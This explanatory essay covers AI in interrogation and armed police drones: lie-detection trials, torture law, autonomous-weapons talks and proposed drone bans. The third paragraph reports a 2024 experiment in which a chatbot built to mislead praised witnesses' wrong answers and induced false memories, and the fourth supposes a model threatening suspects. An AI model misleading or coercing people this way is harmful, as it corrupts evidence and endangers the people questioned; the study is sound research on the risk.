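Interrogators question people, and some also hurt them to get answers. Language models can do the questioning in dozens of languages, keep track of every answer and compare it with phone records while the person is still talking. As early as 1983, the CIA's in-house journal described a computer program that questioned an alleged agent and used his answers to choose later questions.

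The best-known trials of AI lie detectors involved travellers rather than criminal suspects. From 2016 to 2019 the European Union funded iBorderCtrl, in which a computer-generated border guard questioned volunteers through a webcam while software analysed their faces for signs of lying. In an early test with about 30 people, the software was right roughly three-quarters of the time. If it were equally accurate for honest and dishonest people, it would wrongly flag about one honest traveller in four. A reporter for The Intercept answered its 16 questions truthfully at the Hungarian border, and it classified four of the answers as false. The EU's AI Act doesn't ban police and border guards from using such lie detectors, but classes them as high-risk.

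A chatbot that questions witnesses can produce bad evidence even if it doesn't try to read faces. In a 2024 experiment by Samantha Chan, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 200 people watched a video of a robbery, and some then answered misleading questions from a language model that praised their wrong answers. Those people formed more than three times as many false memories as people who weren't questioned. The researchers designed the chatbot to mislead, so the result may not apply to a careful one. But police who wanted a particular story could use a similar chatbot to get it, and one model could question thousands of witnesses at once.

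Questioning on that scale could also help a government with surveillance. Checking a long list of suspects takes many officers, but a model could phone every suspect on the same day and refer to officers only those whose stories seemed inconsistent. Guilty people could lie to it. People often answer the police because they fear being held in a cell or having a brother arrested. A model could make the same threats, but unless software could impose the penalty, they would work only if officers were willing to carry them out.

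Physical coercion is harder to automate when it involves handling the victim, because the torturer has to keep him alive and notice when he is ready to talk. But officials can make a prisoner suffer through cold, noise or constant light without a guard in the room. This needs no AI, and it removes a guard who might relent or later testify. The UN Convention against Torture allows no exceptions and covers suffering that officials instigate or knowingly tolerate, so it still applies when a government uses a machine to inflict the suffering.

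### Rules for war and rules for police

At a meeting in Geneva in November 2026, members of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. About 100 countries supported binding rules, Khaama Press reports, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a measure. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

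Even a binding treaty might not apply to most police work, and a government that wanted autonomous weapons for its police could argue that they weren't covered. Governments wrote the convention for armed conflict, and its text excludes riots and isolated acts of violence. It has still had some influence outside war. According to Chronik der Mauer, it led East Germany to remove the automatic firing devices from its border.

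In an armed conflict, a soldier may generally shoot an enemy fighter who isn't threatening anyone. Under human rights law, police may kill deliberately only when strictly unavoidable to protect life, so they can't kill someone merely for belonging to a gang. The Straits Times' *US officials see closer ties with Trump ally Prince's security firm* quotes Gorkowski defending the Haitian campaign as "a war situation". Human Rights Watch treats the strikes as policing. It analysed seven videos of drone attacks and found that some of the people in them were armed, but none seemed to pose an imminent threat to life. Many of the strikes therefore look unlawful by the policing standard, even if contractors carried them out, because the UN human rights office says contractors have the same obligations as police.

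Gorkowski's view has some merit, since the gangs hold territory and fight with military rifles. But calling a campaign a war also suits a government that doesn't want to make arrests, and the laws of war would still forbid deliberate attacks on civilians.

Some rules are looser for police than for armies. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids armies to use tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it to control riots. Under the convention, Chandigarh's police could therefore drop tear gas on protesters, while the Indian army couldn't drop it on enemy soldiers.

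Human rights law also applies the same tests to a killing by police whether the weapon is a drone or an officer's pistol. A country that wants to bar its police from using armed machines altogether has to pass its own law.

### Whether police should have armed drones

Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, writes in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (30 November 2026) that many Americans are realising that no laws protect them from such machines. This is slightly overstated, because a 2018 federal law forbids people to fly a drone armed with a dangerous weapon unless the aviation regulator permits it. But that law doesn't apply to robots on the ground.

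Guariglia had made the case for a ban in June, in *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*. He argued that companies' own ethical commitments were doing more than the law to keep weapons off police drones, and that those commitments were weakening. Adam Bry, the head of Skydio, a large supplier of police drones, had said that the company was wrong to suggest it would stop the military from arming its products. His statement shows how easily a company can abandon a limit it set for itself, but he was answering a question about the military, so it doesn't establish what Skydio would let police do.

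His other example was Campus Guardian Angel, a company that planned to test drones in schools in Georgia and Florida in autumn 2026. The drones are designed to distract a gunman, crash into him or spray him with an irritant. The EFF objects that the company's demonstrations used stationary mannequins, and that a gunman who shot at a small drone might hit children running away behind it. Better tests could address the first objection, and perhaps the second.

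The EFF's older argument, from San Francisco's 2022 debate, is that police come to use equipment meant for extreme cases in ordinary ones. That would be harder to answer, because no test of a drone can show how a police department will use it ten years later.

Supporters of the drones think they would save lives. The National Police Association, an American charity that supports the police, endorsed a 2025 bill to let departments try "de-escalation" drones, arguing that officers need better tools against active shooters. A drone might reach a gunman before any officer could, and its operator could wait to see whether he surrendered. At a siege, a drone with pepper spray might replace an officer with a rifle. The EFF's proposed ban would prevent this, because it covers any bodily harm by a drone or robot, including harm from pepper spray, rubber bullets and tasers. That is a drawback of the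 ban, but an exception for less-lethal weapons would also permit what Chandigarh's police did.

Most American rules and proposals are narrower than what the EFF recommends. San Francisco approved deadly force by police robots in 2022 and then banned it, but the EFF says cities should also ban lesser force and cover drones. A New York City council member has proposed making the police department's policy against arming robots law, but her bill would not apply to drones, according to CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots*. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* reports that a New York State bill would stop civilians from arming robots but exempt the police, whereas a Montana proposal would cover the police too.

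Congressional negotiators added a provision to a January 2026 spending bill to stop the Department of Homeland Security from buying armed long-range drones or arming the ones it had. The Coast Guard, part of the department, was buying large drones of a type that can carry missiles, though it had not told Congress of any plan to arm them. The first version would also have stopped the Pentagon from buying armed drones, a mistake the House had to correct, according to Roll Call's *Spending bill would block DHS from arming long-range drones* (2026).
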